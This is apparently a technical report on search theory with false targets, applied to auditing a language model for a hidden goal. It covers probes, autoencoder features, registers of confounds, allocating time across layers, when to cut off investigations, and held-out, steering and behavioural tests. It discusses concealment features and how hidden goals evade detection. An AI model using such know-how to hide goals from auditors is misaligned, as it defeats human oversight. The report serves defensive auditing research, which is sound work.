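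For false targets alone, halving τ is likewise worth as much as halving δ. The two changes are no longer equal when an audit has both kinds of false contact, which most audits probably do. The expected time is then

T = (1 + ντ)z/λ + δτ(1 − e^(−z)).

With 20 false targets and one noise contact per hour, the chance of success in 100 hours is 0.56. Halving the noise rate raises it to 0.69, and halving the investigation time raises it to 0.78, because quicker investigations save time on both false targets and noise contacts. A tool that collects texts that activate a feature at all strengths might therefore help more than a statistical correction that removes half the chance hits.

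A more sensitive scan can make an audit slower. Suppose a change to the scan multiplies λ by a and the noise-contact rate by b. Comparing the effective rates before and after shows that the change helps only if

b < a + (a − 1)/(ντ).

In the example, where ντ is 3, doubling λ helps only if ντ grows by a factor of less than 2.33. If ντ triples, the effective rate falls from 0.0125 to 0.010 per hour, and the chance of success falls from 0.71 to 0.63. If ντ started at 0.1, it could grow almost twelvefold before doubling λ stopped helping. The most common way to make a probe more sensitive is to lower its alarm threshold, which a later section covers in detail.

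False targets can take up only a limited amount of time, but a more sensitive scan can raise that limit. Suppose the new scan doubles λ but responds to 60 harmless features instead of 20. The limit rises to 180 hours, longer than the whole audit, and the chance of success in 100 hours falls from 0.90 to 0.52.

Faster scanning raises the effective rate only up to a limit. Running the same probe over twice as many new texts per hour doubles both λ and ν, so the effective rate stays below λ/(ντ) however fast the scan becomes. In the example, this limit is 0.0167 per hour, so the chance of success in 100 hours can't exceed 0.81. Iida and colleagues assume that scanning stops during an investigation, which fits a ship with one crew better than an audit, where the probe can run on a computer while the auditor reads. The same limit applies to such an audit because the auditor spends all her time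 on investigations, and her rate of progress depends on how many noise contacts come with each real one and how long each contact takes to investigate.

Fast scanning is much more useful when there are false targets. An instantaneous scan of the example region would give the auditor a list containing the real target and about 20 false ones, and she could clear that list in roughly 60 hours.

### The value of a register

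An auditor can mark false targets by keeping a register of harmless features and other confounds she has already identified. Without a register, she investigates a false target again each time the scan raises it, so each hour of scanning raises λδ false contacts for as long as the audit lasts, as with noise. In the example with 20 false targets, the chance of success is 0.90 with a register and 0.71 without one.

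Moore similarly noted that stationary decoys are "relatively ineffective" against a searcher who can plot their positions. The model with constant rates then no longer applies, because the probabilities change each time the searcher classifies a decoy.

A register only helps if the auditor recognises a known confound, such as fiction, when it comes up again. Suppose she fails a fifth of the time and investigates the confound as if it were new. Her chance of success is then 0.84. This is still well above 0.71, so an imperfect register is worth keeping, but the effort spent on false targets no longer has an upper limit and grows at a fifth of the rate it would without a register.

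She can also lose the whole register, for example by retraining her autoencoder. If this happens after 50 hours, and the new autoencoder produces 20 harmless features, her chance of success after 100 hours is 0.81 instead of 0.90. Each further loss can add up to δτ hours to the search, so an auditor who retrains often enough loses as much time as she would to noise. Retraining may still be worthwhile if the new autoencoder is more likely to represent the hidden goal. Recording the texts that activated each harmless feature, as well as its number, should make it easier to recognise similar features in the new set.

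### A comparison with simulated searches

McCray's simulations vary both the number of false targets and the time needed to identify them. The search region has an area of 100 units. In the standard setting, it contains about ten false targets scattered at random and about seven more clustered around the likely position of the real target. The searcher has 200 units of time. In the version closest to the formula, the searcher follows a single plan and investigates every contact until identifying it.

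Covering the region evenly with an effort of 1 takes 100 units of time, so λ is 0.01. The table compares McCray's results with the formula for 17 false targets.

| Mean time to identify a false target | Simulated chance of success | Chance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Both columns fall steadily. The simulated searcher does better throughout, probably because he starts with a rough idea of where the target is and scans there more heavily, while the formula is for evenly spread effort. He does so even though his task is harder than the formula assumes, since he also needs time to identify the real target. McCray set this at three quarters of the time for a false one.

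More false targets also lowered the chance of success. Raising the number of scattered false targets from about 5 to 20 reduced it from 0.86 to 0.60 when there were few clustered ones, and from 0.52 to 0.40 when there were many. In the standard setting, the chance was 0.65. Doubling the number of false targets in both groups reduced it to 0.40, and doubling the identification times reduced it to 0.44. The margins of error are about 0.07 and 0.05, so the two effects could be equal, as they would be if number and investigation time were interchangeable. The simulations exclude noise contacts, so they don't test the other formula.

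In one case, adding scattered false targets did not lower the chance of success. For plans that let the searcher break off an investigation and that are updated after each of 16 sorties, the chance was 0.74 with about 5 scattered false targets and 0.75 with about 20. McCray had expected a decline and suggests that updating the plan prevented it. This is doubtful because the single-sortie version, which is never updated, also showed almost no change, at 0.55 and 0.54. The result also depends on the clustered false targets. When there was less than one of these on average, the chance of success with 16 sorties fell from 0.86 to 0.56 as scattered false targets increased. The formula assumes that the searcher completes every investigation, so it may overstate the effort lost to false targets when the searcher can stop early.

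The position of the false targets may matter as well as their number. The searcher who completed every investigation succeeded in 52 per cent of searches when there were about 19 false targets, most of them clustered near the real one, and in 60 per cent when there were about 21, nearly all of them scattered. The margins of error are about 7 points each, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, one would expect clustering to lower the success rate, because a searcher meets more false targets if they lie where he scans most.

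## Where to search when false targets are unevenly spread

Most searches cover several regions, and the false targets are rarely spread evenly over them. One layer of a network may hold dozens of harmless features that look suspicious, while another holds almost none. A searcher must weigh the chance that the target is in a region against the time needed to check the false targets there. Sometimes she should start in a region where the target is less likely to be, because it has fewer false targets to check.

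### The allocation rule

Stone, Stanshine and Persinger solved this problem in 1972 for false targets that follow a Poisson distribution. McCray restates their solution in a general form that lets the searcher break off an investigation. The simpler version below assumes that she investigates every contact until she identifies it. McCray notes that finishing every investigation is the best policy if the real target takes at least as long to identify as a false one.

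Let p be the probability that the target is in a given region, and let δ be the expected number of false targets there. Effort z now means hours of scanning in that region. The detection function b(z) is the probability that z hours of scanning produce a contact on the target if it is there, and its slope b′(z) is the rate at which that probability grows. As before, the scan picks up false targets as readily as the real one, and each false target takes τ hours to check, once only.

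Suppose the searcher scans one region for a little longer, by dz hours. Her chance of success grows by p·b′(z)·dz. She spends dz hours on the scan itself and, on average, a further δτ·b′(z)·dz hours on the false targets it raises. Her gain per hour of total time is therefore

p·b′(z)/(1 + δτ·b′(z)).

If this quantity is higher in one region than in another, she can do better by moving some time to the first. In the best plan, it therefore has the same value in every region she searches and is no higher in any region she doesn't. Because b′(z) falls as scanning continues, each region gives diminishing returns, so a plan that satisfies this condition is the best one.

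The numerator is the searcher's rate of progress if false targets took no time to investigate. In the denominator, the 1 stands for the hour of scanning and δτ·b′(z) for the investigation time it adds. If δ is zero everywhere, the rule reduces to the classical one, which equalises p·b′(z).

Turning the fraction upside down makes the effect of false targets easier to see. The number of hours that a region charges per unit of success probability is

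1/(p·b′(z)) + δτ/p.

The first term is the scanning time needed per unit of detection probability, which rises as the easy gains run out. The second is the extra time spent on false targets, which stays constant throughout the search. Many false targets therefore make a region much less attractive at the start, when the first term is small, but they matter less as that term grows in every region. Noise instead multiplies the first term, which becomes (1 + ντ)/(p·b′(z)) if noise contacts arrive at rate ν in a region, so noise remains just as important late in the search.

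McCray's version equalizes the same kind of marginal return across all possible uses of time, including further work on contacts the searcher has found but not yet identified. *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* covers the case where the searcher must accept or reject each contact immediately. It uses the Kuhn–Tucker theorem, which is a general form of the same argument.

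### An example with two regions

Suppose that region A holds the target with probability 0.6, and that investigating all its false targets would take two hours on average, so δτ = 2. Region B holds the target with probability 0.4 and has no false targets. In both regions, b(z) = 1 − e^(−z), a detection rate of 1 per hour. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

At the start b′ is 1, so A returns 0.6/(1 + 2) = 0.2 per hour and B returns 0.4. The searcher should begin with B, although the target is more likely to be in A. She searches B until its return falls to A's 0.2, which takes 0.69 hours, and then divides her time between the two. The table shows three ways to use three hours of searching.

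| | Best plan | Plan that ignores false targets | No false targets to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours scanning A | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.70 |
| Hours investigating in A | 1.12 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Hours scanning B | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Chance of success | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The plan in the middle column always scans where the target currently seems likeliest, and spends time on investigations as they come up. False targets reduce its chance of success by 0.20, from 0.78 to 0.58. Planning for false targets recovers less than 0.02 of that loss. Most of the loss comes from time that the searcher must spend on investigation under any sensible plan, because a three-hour search has to include a region with a 60 per cent chance of holding the target.

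The order of work can matter more. Suppose a searcher divides three hours of scanning as if there were no false targets, and finishes with A before she starts on B. She needs 1.70 hours to scan A and another 1.64 to investigate what she finds there, so she runs out of time before reaching B. Her chance of success is 0.46.

Planning for false targets also helps more in a short search. With 0.69 hours, the best plan searches only B and succeeds with probability 0.20, against 0.13 for the plan that ignores false targets. With six hours, both plans succeed with probability 0.88. Planning helps more, too, when one region's false targets would take far more time than the whole search allows. If δτ in A is 20 instead of 2, the best three-hour plan spends nearly all its time in B and succeeds with probability 0.38. The plan that ignores false targets spends all three hours in A and succeeds with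 probability 0.09.

### Searching one look at a time

Scanning is often done in separate looks, such as one run of a probe over a new batch of texts. *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity* (Kress, Lin and Szechtman, 2008) gives the best order of looks for one such case. In its example, a hostage is hidden in one of several city blocks. An unreliable sensor examines one block at a time, and whenever it reports a detection, a ground team checks the block. If the hostage is there, the team always finds him, even if the sensor gave the wrong address. If he isn't, the team clears the entire block and nobody searches it again.

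Each block has five numbers. The current probability that the target is there is π. A look takes c hours and produces a detection with probability p if the target is in the block and with probability q if it isn't. (This p is the sensitivity of one look, and π takes over the role that p had above.) Clearing a block after a false detection takes C hours. To minimise the expected time until a correct detection, the searcher should always look next at the block with the highest value of

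pπ/(c + qC).

This has the same form as the continuous rule, the chance of success divided by the sum of the scanning time and the expected investigation time. The ratio omits the time needed to rescue the hostage after the sensor finds the right block, because the order of search does not change that time on average.

The proof starts by comparing two plans that differ only in the order of two neighbouring looks, at blocks i and j. Looking at i first saves time if the target is in i and the look detects it, because the searcher then avoids the look at j and any false detection there. On average this saves p_iπ_i(c_j + q_jC_j) hours. Looking at j first saves p_jπ_j(c_i + q_iC_i) hours by the same reasoning. So i should come first exactly when its ratio is higher.

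The rest of the argument is by induction on the number of blocks. A false detection removes one block and leaves a smaller problem of the same type, for which the rule is best by the induction hypothesis. We can then move the block with the highest ratio forward in any plan, one place at a time, without making the plan worse, until it comes first.

For an audit, a block could be a family of related features small enough for an auditor to read through in full. Suppose family X holds the target with probability 0.6 and family Y with probability 0.4. A look takes one hour and has a sensitivity of 0.5 in either family. It raises a false contact with probability 0.3 in X and 0.05 in Y, and clearing a family takes 20 hours. X scores 0.3/(1 + 6) = 0.043 and Y scores 0.2/(1 + 1) = 0.10, so the auditor starts with Y, though she would have started with X if there were no false contacts. If she finds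 nothing, the probability that Y holds the target falls to 0.26. X then scores 0.053 and Y 0.065, so she looks at Y again. If the second look also finds nothing, X scores 0.060 and Y 0.039, and she moves to X.

A false detection in one block changes the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. The searcher can therefore plan the whole sequence of looks in advance, assuming that nothing turns up, and then skip the blocks that the team has cleared. Kress and colleagues also treat two extreme cases. If investigations take far longer than looks, the rule becomes pπ/q, which maximises the chance that the first detection is the real one. If investigations take no time and all looks take equally long, the rule becomes pπ, which gives the highest possible chance of detection for any number of looks.

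The model fits a small feature family better than a layer, because a layer has thousands of other features that can produce false contacts after one suspicious feature has been cleared. Stone, Stanshine and Persinger's rule allows for these further false contacts. Both models also assume that another look has a fresh chance of success, which in an audit is true only if the look uses new material.

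### When to revise the plan

So far, the searcher has fixed her plan before starting. Stone called this a *non-adaptive* plan. She still investigates contacts and stops once she finds the target, but nothing else she learns changes where she searches next. With an *adaptive* plan, she uses each result as it arrives to decide where to search, and also considers what later results might show. With a *semi-adaptive* plan, she follows a fixed plan but recalculates it at set times from everything she has learned.

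Stone proved that the best semi-adaptive plan finds the target at least as quickly, on average, as the best non-adaptive plan, and that the best adaptive plan is at least as quick as either. But adaptive plans are very hard to calculate. McCray could find only one in the literature, Dobbie's plan for two boxes and a single false target. According to *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, the best plan may depend on where and when the searcher found each false target as well as on how many there were.

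The benefit of a revision depends on how much the searcher can learn about the hidden false targets from those already found. The Poisson distribution is Dobbie's exception because of a standard property. If the number of false targets is Poisson with mean m, and a scan raises each of them independently with probability b, then the number raised and the number still hidden are independent, with means mb and m(1 − b). A searcher who has found twice as many as she expected should therefore still expect m(1 − b) more. Dobbie also showed that a searcher with the least information about the false targets should assume a Poisson distribution.

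The table compares this with two other distributions that also have a mean of ten. In the second column, the searcher knows that there are exactly ten false targets. In the last column, she thinks the region is equally likely to be quiet, with two false targets on average, or cluttered, with 18. In each case, she has scanned enough to raise half of the false targets. The entries are the expected number of false targets still hidden.

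| False targets found | Exactly ten | Poisson, mean ten | Quiet or cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 9.0 |

With a known number, early false targets are good news. In a region that may be cluttered, they are a warning.

Networks probably resemble the last column more than the others. Confounds tend to come in groups, because many features can respond to the same harmless theme. Groups of similar probes, like those Natarajan and colleagues found, are also likely to raise false alarms on the same texts. An auditor who finds five harmless fiction features in her first hours in a layer should therefore expect more of them there and allow more time for checking them.

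Even so, revising the plan may gain little. In the two-region example, suppose that δτ in A is either 0 or 4, with equal probability, instead of exactly 2. A fixed plan based on the average succeeds with probability 0.627. A searcher who knew the true value from the start would succeed with probability 0.634, and revising can't do better than that. If δτ is instead either 0 or 40, the two probabilities are 0.46 and 0.58, so revising could help much more. The searcher can also learn which case she is in by scanning A briefly and counting the contacts before she investigates any, since the count alone is enough to identify a cluttered region.

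### Two simulations of revised plans

McCray notes that if the false targets are Poisson and the searcher finishes every investigation, the best semi-adaptive plan is the same as the best non-adaptive one. When the searcher updates the plan, she knows that she has not yet found the target, but the original plan already accounted for this, because its later steps are only carried out if the earlier ones fail. She also knows how many false targets she has found, but because they are Poisson, this tells her nothing about the rest. Since she finishes every investigation, there are no unresolved contacts to consider either. The recalculated plan is therefore the remainder of the old one.

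Yet two simulation studies found that revision helped. In the first, a 1973 report that McCray summarises, Stone let the searcher finish each investigation at once and compared revised plans with fixed ones. Revision shortened the mean time to identify the target by up to 30 per cent. The advantage was greatest when there were few false targets and each took a lot of effort to investigate, and smaller when the target's probability was concentrated in a few cells. Revision would have gained nothing if the number of false targets were Poisson, so Stone's presumably followed another distribution, such as a known total. That would also explain why the gain was greatest when there were few false targets, since finding one of only two, for example, halves the number left.

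McCray ran the second study, whose main comparison used more than 10,000 simulated searches in the standard setting from the previous section. Identifying a false target took 16 units of time on average, and identifying the real one took 12. A fixed plan succeeded in 51 per cent of the searches, and a semi-adaptive plan, recalculated after each of 16 sorties, in 68 per cent. A third plan, which also used the contacts found so far to re-estimate where the real and false targets lay, succeeded in 80 per cent.

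McCray's false targets followed a Poisson distribution, so the gains must have another source. The increase from 51 to 68 per cent comes from unfinished investigations. The real target was quicker to identify than a false one, so the longer a contact went unidentified, the less likely it was to be the target. All three plans let the searcher abandon a contact before identifying it. After each sortie, a semi-adaptive searcher could reconsider which abandoned contacts to spend more time on, but a searcher following the fixed plan could not.

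The 51 per cent is also a low starting point, because among single-sortie plans, the one that let the searcher break off an investigation did worse than those under which she finished every one. As the number of sorties grew, the semi-adaptive plans that allowed breaking off soon overtook these. The 17-point gain therefore applies to a searcher who can leave a contact and return to it. An auditor who investigates every contact to the end should not expect as much from replanning alone.

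The rise from 68 to 80 per cent came instead from correcting the searcher's starting map, which was centred on the middle of the region when the true cluster usually lay elsewhere. The clustered false targets represented aircraft wreckage, so their positions helped to locate the real target. The third plan fitted a model with an even background and one elliptical cluster to the contacts found so far. It corrected for the amount of scanning in each place, because five contacts in an area that has had a tenth of the usual effort may indicate about 50 objects. The searcher then moved her map towards the fitted cluster as she covered more of the region.

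The simulated regions came from the same model that the searcher fitted, which favours the third plan. The third plan clearly beat the ordinary semi-adaptive plan when there were at least 3.5 clustered false targets on average. With fewer than one, it did slightly but not significantly worse, possibly because it directed the searcher to clusters that did not exist. When McCray made the searcher finish every investigation, re-estimating the map did not visibly improve the search.

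An audit would have to meet a similar condition for false contacts to help locate the target. A concealment feature that is active because of a hidden goal is like the aircraft's wing, because finding it makes the surrounding layer or prompts more promising. A feature for card tricks is like a rock. Both look like false targets once the auditor has identified them, but only the concealment feature should raise her estimate of p for that region. The card-trick feature, if it belongs to a cluster, raises only her estimate of δ.

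### Planning an audit by layer

To apply the rule, an auditor first divides the network into regions, such as layers or families of features, and estimates δ for each. She can do this by running the same scan on models she knows are clean, such as versions of the model from before the suspect training stage. Every contact in a clean model is false, so she can count the contacts without investigating them. She should repeat the scan with new texts and count only the contacts that reappear, because the others are noise. If the scan raises only half of the features it could raise, she should double the count. To estimate τ, however, she has to investigate a sample of the contacts.

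The auditor could also use several clean models to check the Poisson assumption, since the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. Suppose scans of the same layer in five clean models raise 2, 3, 19, 1 and 25 false targets. The mean is 10, but the variance is 125, which is far too high for a Poisson distribution. The average is then a poor guide to the next model, and the auditor should revise her estimate after a short trial scan.

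Estimates of δ from scans of clean models can also be too low in the regions where a hidden goal has left traces. The goal may bring its own false contacts, such as features for concealment or for being observed, which a clean model would lack. These extra contacts are less of a problem if they point towards the target, but they still take time to investigate.

In this example, an audit has 100 hours to search three layers. The detection rate is 0.1 per hour of scanning in each layer, and a false target takes three hours to rule out. These values are again invented.

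| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the target is there | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected false targets | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Return per hour at the start | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 |
| Hours in the best plan | 20 | 46 | 34 |
| Hours if the plan ignores false targets | 6 | 73 | 21 |

The best plan starts with the early layer, where the target is least likely to be, and soon adds the late one. It leaves the middle layer until the auditor has spent about 49 hours on the other two. This plan succeeds with probability 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the plan that ignores false targets. Without any false targets, her chance would be 0.97. As in the smaller example, better planning recovers only about a twelfth of the loss caused by false targets, so an auditor with time to improve her search would gain more from making investigations quicker than from refining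 the schedule.

Under this plan, she moves back and forth between layers as if switching took no work, which is unrealistic if she has to train an autoencoder or collect activations for each one. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that needs time to travel between the places it searches. Its sensor can miss the target but never raises a false alarm. The chance of detection depends only on how many times the robot looks at each place, so it should complete all its looks at a place in a single visit. But choosing the places and the number of looks at each is NP-hard even if all the places lie along a line, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

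With three layers, an auditor can compare every option. If each layer takes ten hours to prepare, searching all three leaves 70 hours for the search and gives a 0.42 chance of success. Leaving out either the early or the middle layer saves ten hours and raises the chance to 0.44. The layer that came first in the plan without preparation time may therefore not be worth searching.

She also needs to record how much scanning she actually does in each layer. Dobbie observed that the effort applied at sea almost always differs from the plan, often by a lot, and that without such a record nobody can work out how many false targets remain. The same applies to an audit when a run fails halfway or the auditor switches layers to follow up an interesting contact.

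The probabilities p are harder to obtain than δ. An auditor can count false contacts in clean models, but she must rely largely on judgement about where a hidden goal would be in the network, so her plan is optimal only relative to her own probabilities. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* distinguishes the chance of success that a searcher calculates from her true chance. It proves that the best plan for a probability map made by combining several others can have a lower true chance of success than a combination of the plans for the separate maps. The true chance approaches 1 if the search continues indefinitely, but this helps little when the budget is fixed.

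In the two-region example, a mistake about p reduces the probability of success more than a mistake about δ. Overlooking the false targets in A reduces it by less than 0.02. If the true probability that the target is in A is 0.9 and the searcher plans with 0.6, her plan succeeds with probability 0.57, while spending all three hours in A would succeed with probability 0.69. An auditor should therefore check how the plan changes under other plausible values of p before refining her estimates of δ.

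## How long to investigate a contact

The search plans described so far mostly assume that the searcher investigates every contact until she has identified it. But as Dobbie notes, she can keep watching a contact while she scans, stop scanning to investigate it, or act as if it were the target. In combat, a crew may be unable to investigate and must then ignore the contact, try to hold it, or attack. A searcher who does investigate can also give up after a while and return later. The best choice depends on how quickly she can tell real contacts from false ones by investigating, and on how bad a wrong decision would be.

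### When to finish an investigation

McCray describes an investigation by three functions, taken from Stone, Stanshine and Persinger. If the contact is the target, a(w) is the probability that w hours of work identify it. If the contact is false, A(w) is the probability that w hours are enough to identify it as false. Work on a contact ends once the searcher has identified it. If she allows at most w hours per contact, the time she can expect to spend on a false one is therefore

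α(w) = ∫ [1 − A(u)] du, taken from 0 to w.

The bracketed term is the probability that a false contact is still unidentified after u hours. Without a limit, α(w) becomes the mean investigation time τ.

To see whether a limit helps, recall that a region charges 1/(p·b′) + δτ/p hours per unit of success probability if the searcher finishes every investigation. With a limit of w hours per contact, an hour of scanning adds p·b′·a(w) to the chance of success and brings δ·b′·α(w) hours of work on false targets, so the charge becomes

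1/(p·b′·a(w)) + (δ/p)·α(w)/a(w).

A longer limit lowers the scanning term on the left because a(w) rises. If α/a never rises with w, a longer limit doesn't raise the investigation term on the right, so the searcher does best with no limit. She should also start investigating each contact immediately, since a contact she has already found offers the same chance as a new one without more scanning. If α/a does rise, a longer limit reduces scanning but requires more investigation per success, so the best limit may be finite.

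In stating this condition, McCray calls α/a "nondecreasing" but then explains that the expected time per unit of probability never increases. The derivation shows that the explanation is right, so "nondecreasing" should read "nonincreasing".

Whether α/a rises or falls as w grows depends on the return from a little more investigation, a′(w)/(1 − A(w)). This is the added chance of identifying the target for each added hour that the searcher expects to spend on a false contact. If the return falls steadily, α/a rises, and if the return rises steadily, α/a falls.

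Suppose that identification times are exponential, with a mean of 12 hours for the real target and 16 for a false one, as in McCray's standard setting if a unit of time is an hour. Then a(w) = 1 − e^(−w/12) and A(w) = 1 − e^(−w/16), and the return is

(1/12)·e^(−w/12)/e^(−w/16) = (1/12)·e^(−w/48).

The return falls as an investigation goes on. The ratio α/a rises from 12 hours for a very short investigation to 16 for an unlimited one, so the searcher should be ready to stop an investigation early. If the means are swapped, the return is (1/16)·e^(w/48), which rises with w, and α/a falls from 16 hours to 12. If they are equal, α/a is constant. In both of these cases, the searcher should finish every investigation.

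When a cut-off is right, the auditor should stop investigating a contact once (p/δ)·a′(w)/(1 − A(w)) falls to the return per hour she could get from the rest of her plan. That return shrinks as the easy gains run out, so the time limit on a contact gets longer as the search goes on.

In one of McCray's examples, the searcher has found four contacts and identified two as false. The other two have probabilities of only 0.10 and 0.09 of being the target. Of the next 100 units of time, the best plan gives about 17 to scanning and 36 to contacts that the scan is likely to raise. The remaining 47 go to the two open contacts, enough to identify them with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.81 if they are real.

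The gain from the right policy depends on how far apart the two means are. Suppose a searcher has 100 hours to find the one real contact in a list of 20. She can finish each contact before starting the next, or divide her time equally among all those still open. The table gives her approximate chance of success under each policy, assuming that times are exponentially distributed and switching takes no time.

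| Mean hours to identify a real contact | Mean hours to identify a false one | Finishing each in turn | Equal time on every open contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

With mean investigation times of 12 and 16 hours, the choice between finishing each contact in turn and cutting investigations off matters only moderately. Finishing each in turn loses more than half of the achievable chance of success if false contacts take four times as long as real ones, and cutting off also loses more than half if real contacts take four times as long as false ones.

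McCray's fixed plan did worse in simulations with cut-offs than without them, even though the means of 12 and 16 favoured cut-offs. A likely reason is that the cut-off depends on p, and the searcher's map usually put the target in the wrong place. The plan would then have given too little time to contacts in the area where the target was. A searcher who finishes every investigation avoids this mistake once she has the contact. Setting a cut-off therefore requires a reasonable estimate of how likely each contact is to be real.

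Interrupting an inspection can also add work. As McCray points out, a crew has to launch a remotely operated vehicle and lower it to the sea floor before an inspection can begin, and raise it again afterwards. The formula does not include this work, which the crew must repeat each time it returns to an abandoned contact.

### Contacts that nobody can refute

A limit on the time spent on each contact is necessary when some contacts are noise, which no inspection can prove false. Their A(w) is zero for every w, so α(w) = w. The ratio w/a(w) grows without bound because a(w) can't exceed 1. A searcher who investigated every contact until she had proved it real or false would spend the rest of her time on the first noise contact.

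Iida and colleagues worked out when she should stop if she wants the best chance of success within a fixed time. Each contact has a *reliability* r, the probability that it comes from the target, which the searcher estimates from the signal. After w hours without success, the chance per hour of confirming the target is

r·a′(w)/(1 − r·a(w)).

The numerator is the rate at which the investigation would succeed at that moment, and the denominator is the probability that it has not succeeded so far. The searcher stops investigating when this ratio equals the chance per hour of success she would have if she went back to scanning under the best plan for the remaining time.

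In the main example, the mean time to confirm a real target is one unit. Contacts arrive every five units on average, and each has a reliability of 0.5. With 20 units left, the searcher should give up on a contact after 2.57 units. If the contact were real, she would have confirmed it by then with probability 0.92, so the probability that it is real has dropped from 0.5 to 0.07. If 3.85 units or less remain when the contact appears, she should keep investigating it until time runs out, because she would probably not get another contact in time to investigate it.

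Reliability also determines whether to investigate a contact at all. In a second example, 80 per cent of contacts have a reliability of 0.9 and the others have 0.5 or 0.1. With ten units of time left, a searcher who ignores a contact of reliability 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.71, compared with about 0.1 if she spends all her remaining time on it. But when little time is left, even this contact is worth investigating. In another case, the two less reliable kinds take twice as long to confirm, and the searcher should still ignore the worst kind but work longer on the others.

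The right limit also depends on the searcher's goal. Iida and colleagues compare their result with a 1979 model by Kisi, in which there are many targets and the searcher tries to find as many as possible. Kisi's searcher gives up on a contact sooner. In an earlier model by Iida, the searcher has unlimited time and wants to find the target as quickly as possible on average, so there is no final phase in which she stays with whatever contact she has.

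In Komiya and colleagues' examples, a searcher who wrongly accepts a false object chases it for an average of 60 of her 160 time units before noticing the mistake. Without noise, she should generally keep investigating until a contact's cause is clear. This agrees with the α/a condition, since real and false objects take the same mean time to judge in these examples, although the model also includes errors that the condition leaves out. She should stop early when there is noise. If a contact has only a 10 per cent chance of being real and a 50 per cent chance of being noise, she should leave it alone until the search is nearly over. She should spend more time on each contact when contacts are rarer.

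### Acting before the question is settled

In *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, the searcher has to accept or reject each contact immediately. Accepting one ends the search, so a wrong acceptance loses whatever further scanning might have found.

A simple calculation shows how severe this is. Suppose the region holds a Poisson number of false targets with mean δ, and the searcher scans it completely. She accepts the real target with probability s and each false one with probability f. She succeeds if she accepts the real target and has not accepted a false one before it. The real target is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, which gives

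P = s·(1 − e^(−δf))/(δf).

With 20 false targets, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the searcher's chance of success is 0.57. She correctly rejects 95 per cent of the false targets she judges, but still commits to a false one with probability 0.39. More scanning can't help, since she has already covered the whole region. Reducing f to 0.01 raises her chance of success to 0.82.

An auditor who may submit only one final answer also loses everything if that answer is wrong, but she can collect contacts before she commits. Collecting alone doesn't help, because if she applies the same pass-or-fail test to every contact and picks at random among those that pass, her chance of being right is again 0.57. Applying a second, independent test with the same error rates to the contacts that passed raises her chance to 0.79, although the two tests together reject the real goal more often than one would, 19 per cent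 of the time.

*When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) studies how long to go on collecting evidence. In its model, a searcher wants to stop a terrorist who is hiding in one of several places and preparing an attack. She can't inspect the places but receives tips, each of which names the right place with probability q. At any time she can raid one place, and a wrong raid ends the search. If she waits too long, the attack happens first. The only other parameters are r, which here is the rate of attacks divided by the rate of tips rather than a reliability, and m, which is how bad an attack is relative to a wrong raid.

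With very many equally likely places, two wrong tips almost never point to the same one, so a place that gets a second tip is almost certainly the right one. The table gives the expected costs of the searcher's three sensible options in this case, with worked values for q = 0.5 and m = 1.

| Option | Expected cost | Tips ten times as frequent as attacks | Tips twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
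| Raid at random at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act on the first tip | (r·m + 1 − q)/(1 + r) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Wait for a second tip to the same place | m·(1 − (q/(q + r))²) | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The searcher should wait for confirmation when tips come quickly but act on the first tip when they come slowly, even though that tip is as likely to be wrong as right. With two equally likely places and m = 1, she should pick a place immediately if tips are no more frequent than attacks, however reliable her informant is. A more reliable informant can also make it worth waiting for more tips, because each tip is more informative.

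With more than two places, the searcher can't decide whether to raid or wait from the leading candidate's probability alone. In one example with four places, she should raid when the probabilities are 0.316, 0.246, 0.246 and 0.191, but wait when they are 0.366, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.134, even though the leading probability is higher. The next tip is more useful in the second case because it may break the tie between the top two.

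Atkinson and colleagues found a simple rule that usually works well. The searcher compares acting now with waiting for exactly one more tip and then acting. Over 84,000 scenarios with three places, this rule came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average. It does worst when attacks are unlikely and have a low cost, because one more tip may then not be enough to change the decision, even if several would be.

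For an auditor, a tip could be a test result that points to one explanation of the model's behaviour, and the attack could be the model's release before she has reported. If she can submit several answers, her problem is closer to a variant in which a wrong raid rules out that place but doesn't end the search. If the searcher in this variant has no time to wait for tips, it is best to raid places in order of the cost of a raid divided by its probability of success, lowest first.

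The main model assumes that tips are independent, but alarms from two probes trained on the same instruction pair are correlated. A second alarm from the same source therefore adds much less than a second tip does in the table.

### Testing a lead in an audit

An auditor with a lead, either a probe hit or a suspicious feature, can usually choose among three kinds of test. Repeating the measurement on *held-out data*, meaning texts that were not used to find the lead, takes the least effort. Intervening in the network takes more effort, and can be done by *steering*, which adds the feature's direction to the activations, or by *ablation*, which removes that direction. Behavioural confirmation usually takes longest. The auditor uses the lead to predict when the model should act on the suspected hidden goal, then checks whether the unmodified model does so.

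| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open | What a negative result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The association is probably not due to chance | The detector may respond to a harmless correlate | A chance hit, or a goal that the new texts don't activate |
| Steering or ablation | Changing the feature changes the output | The intervention may have opened a pathway that the model doesn't normally use | No role in the tested behaviour, or a backup elsewhere in the network |
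| Behavioural confirmation | The model acts as the suspected goal predicts | Another goal, or another mechanism, may produce the same behaviour | No such goal, or prompts that fail to bring it out |

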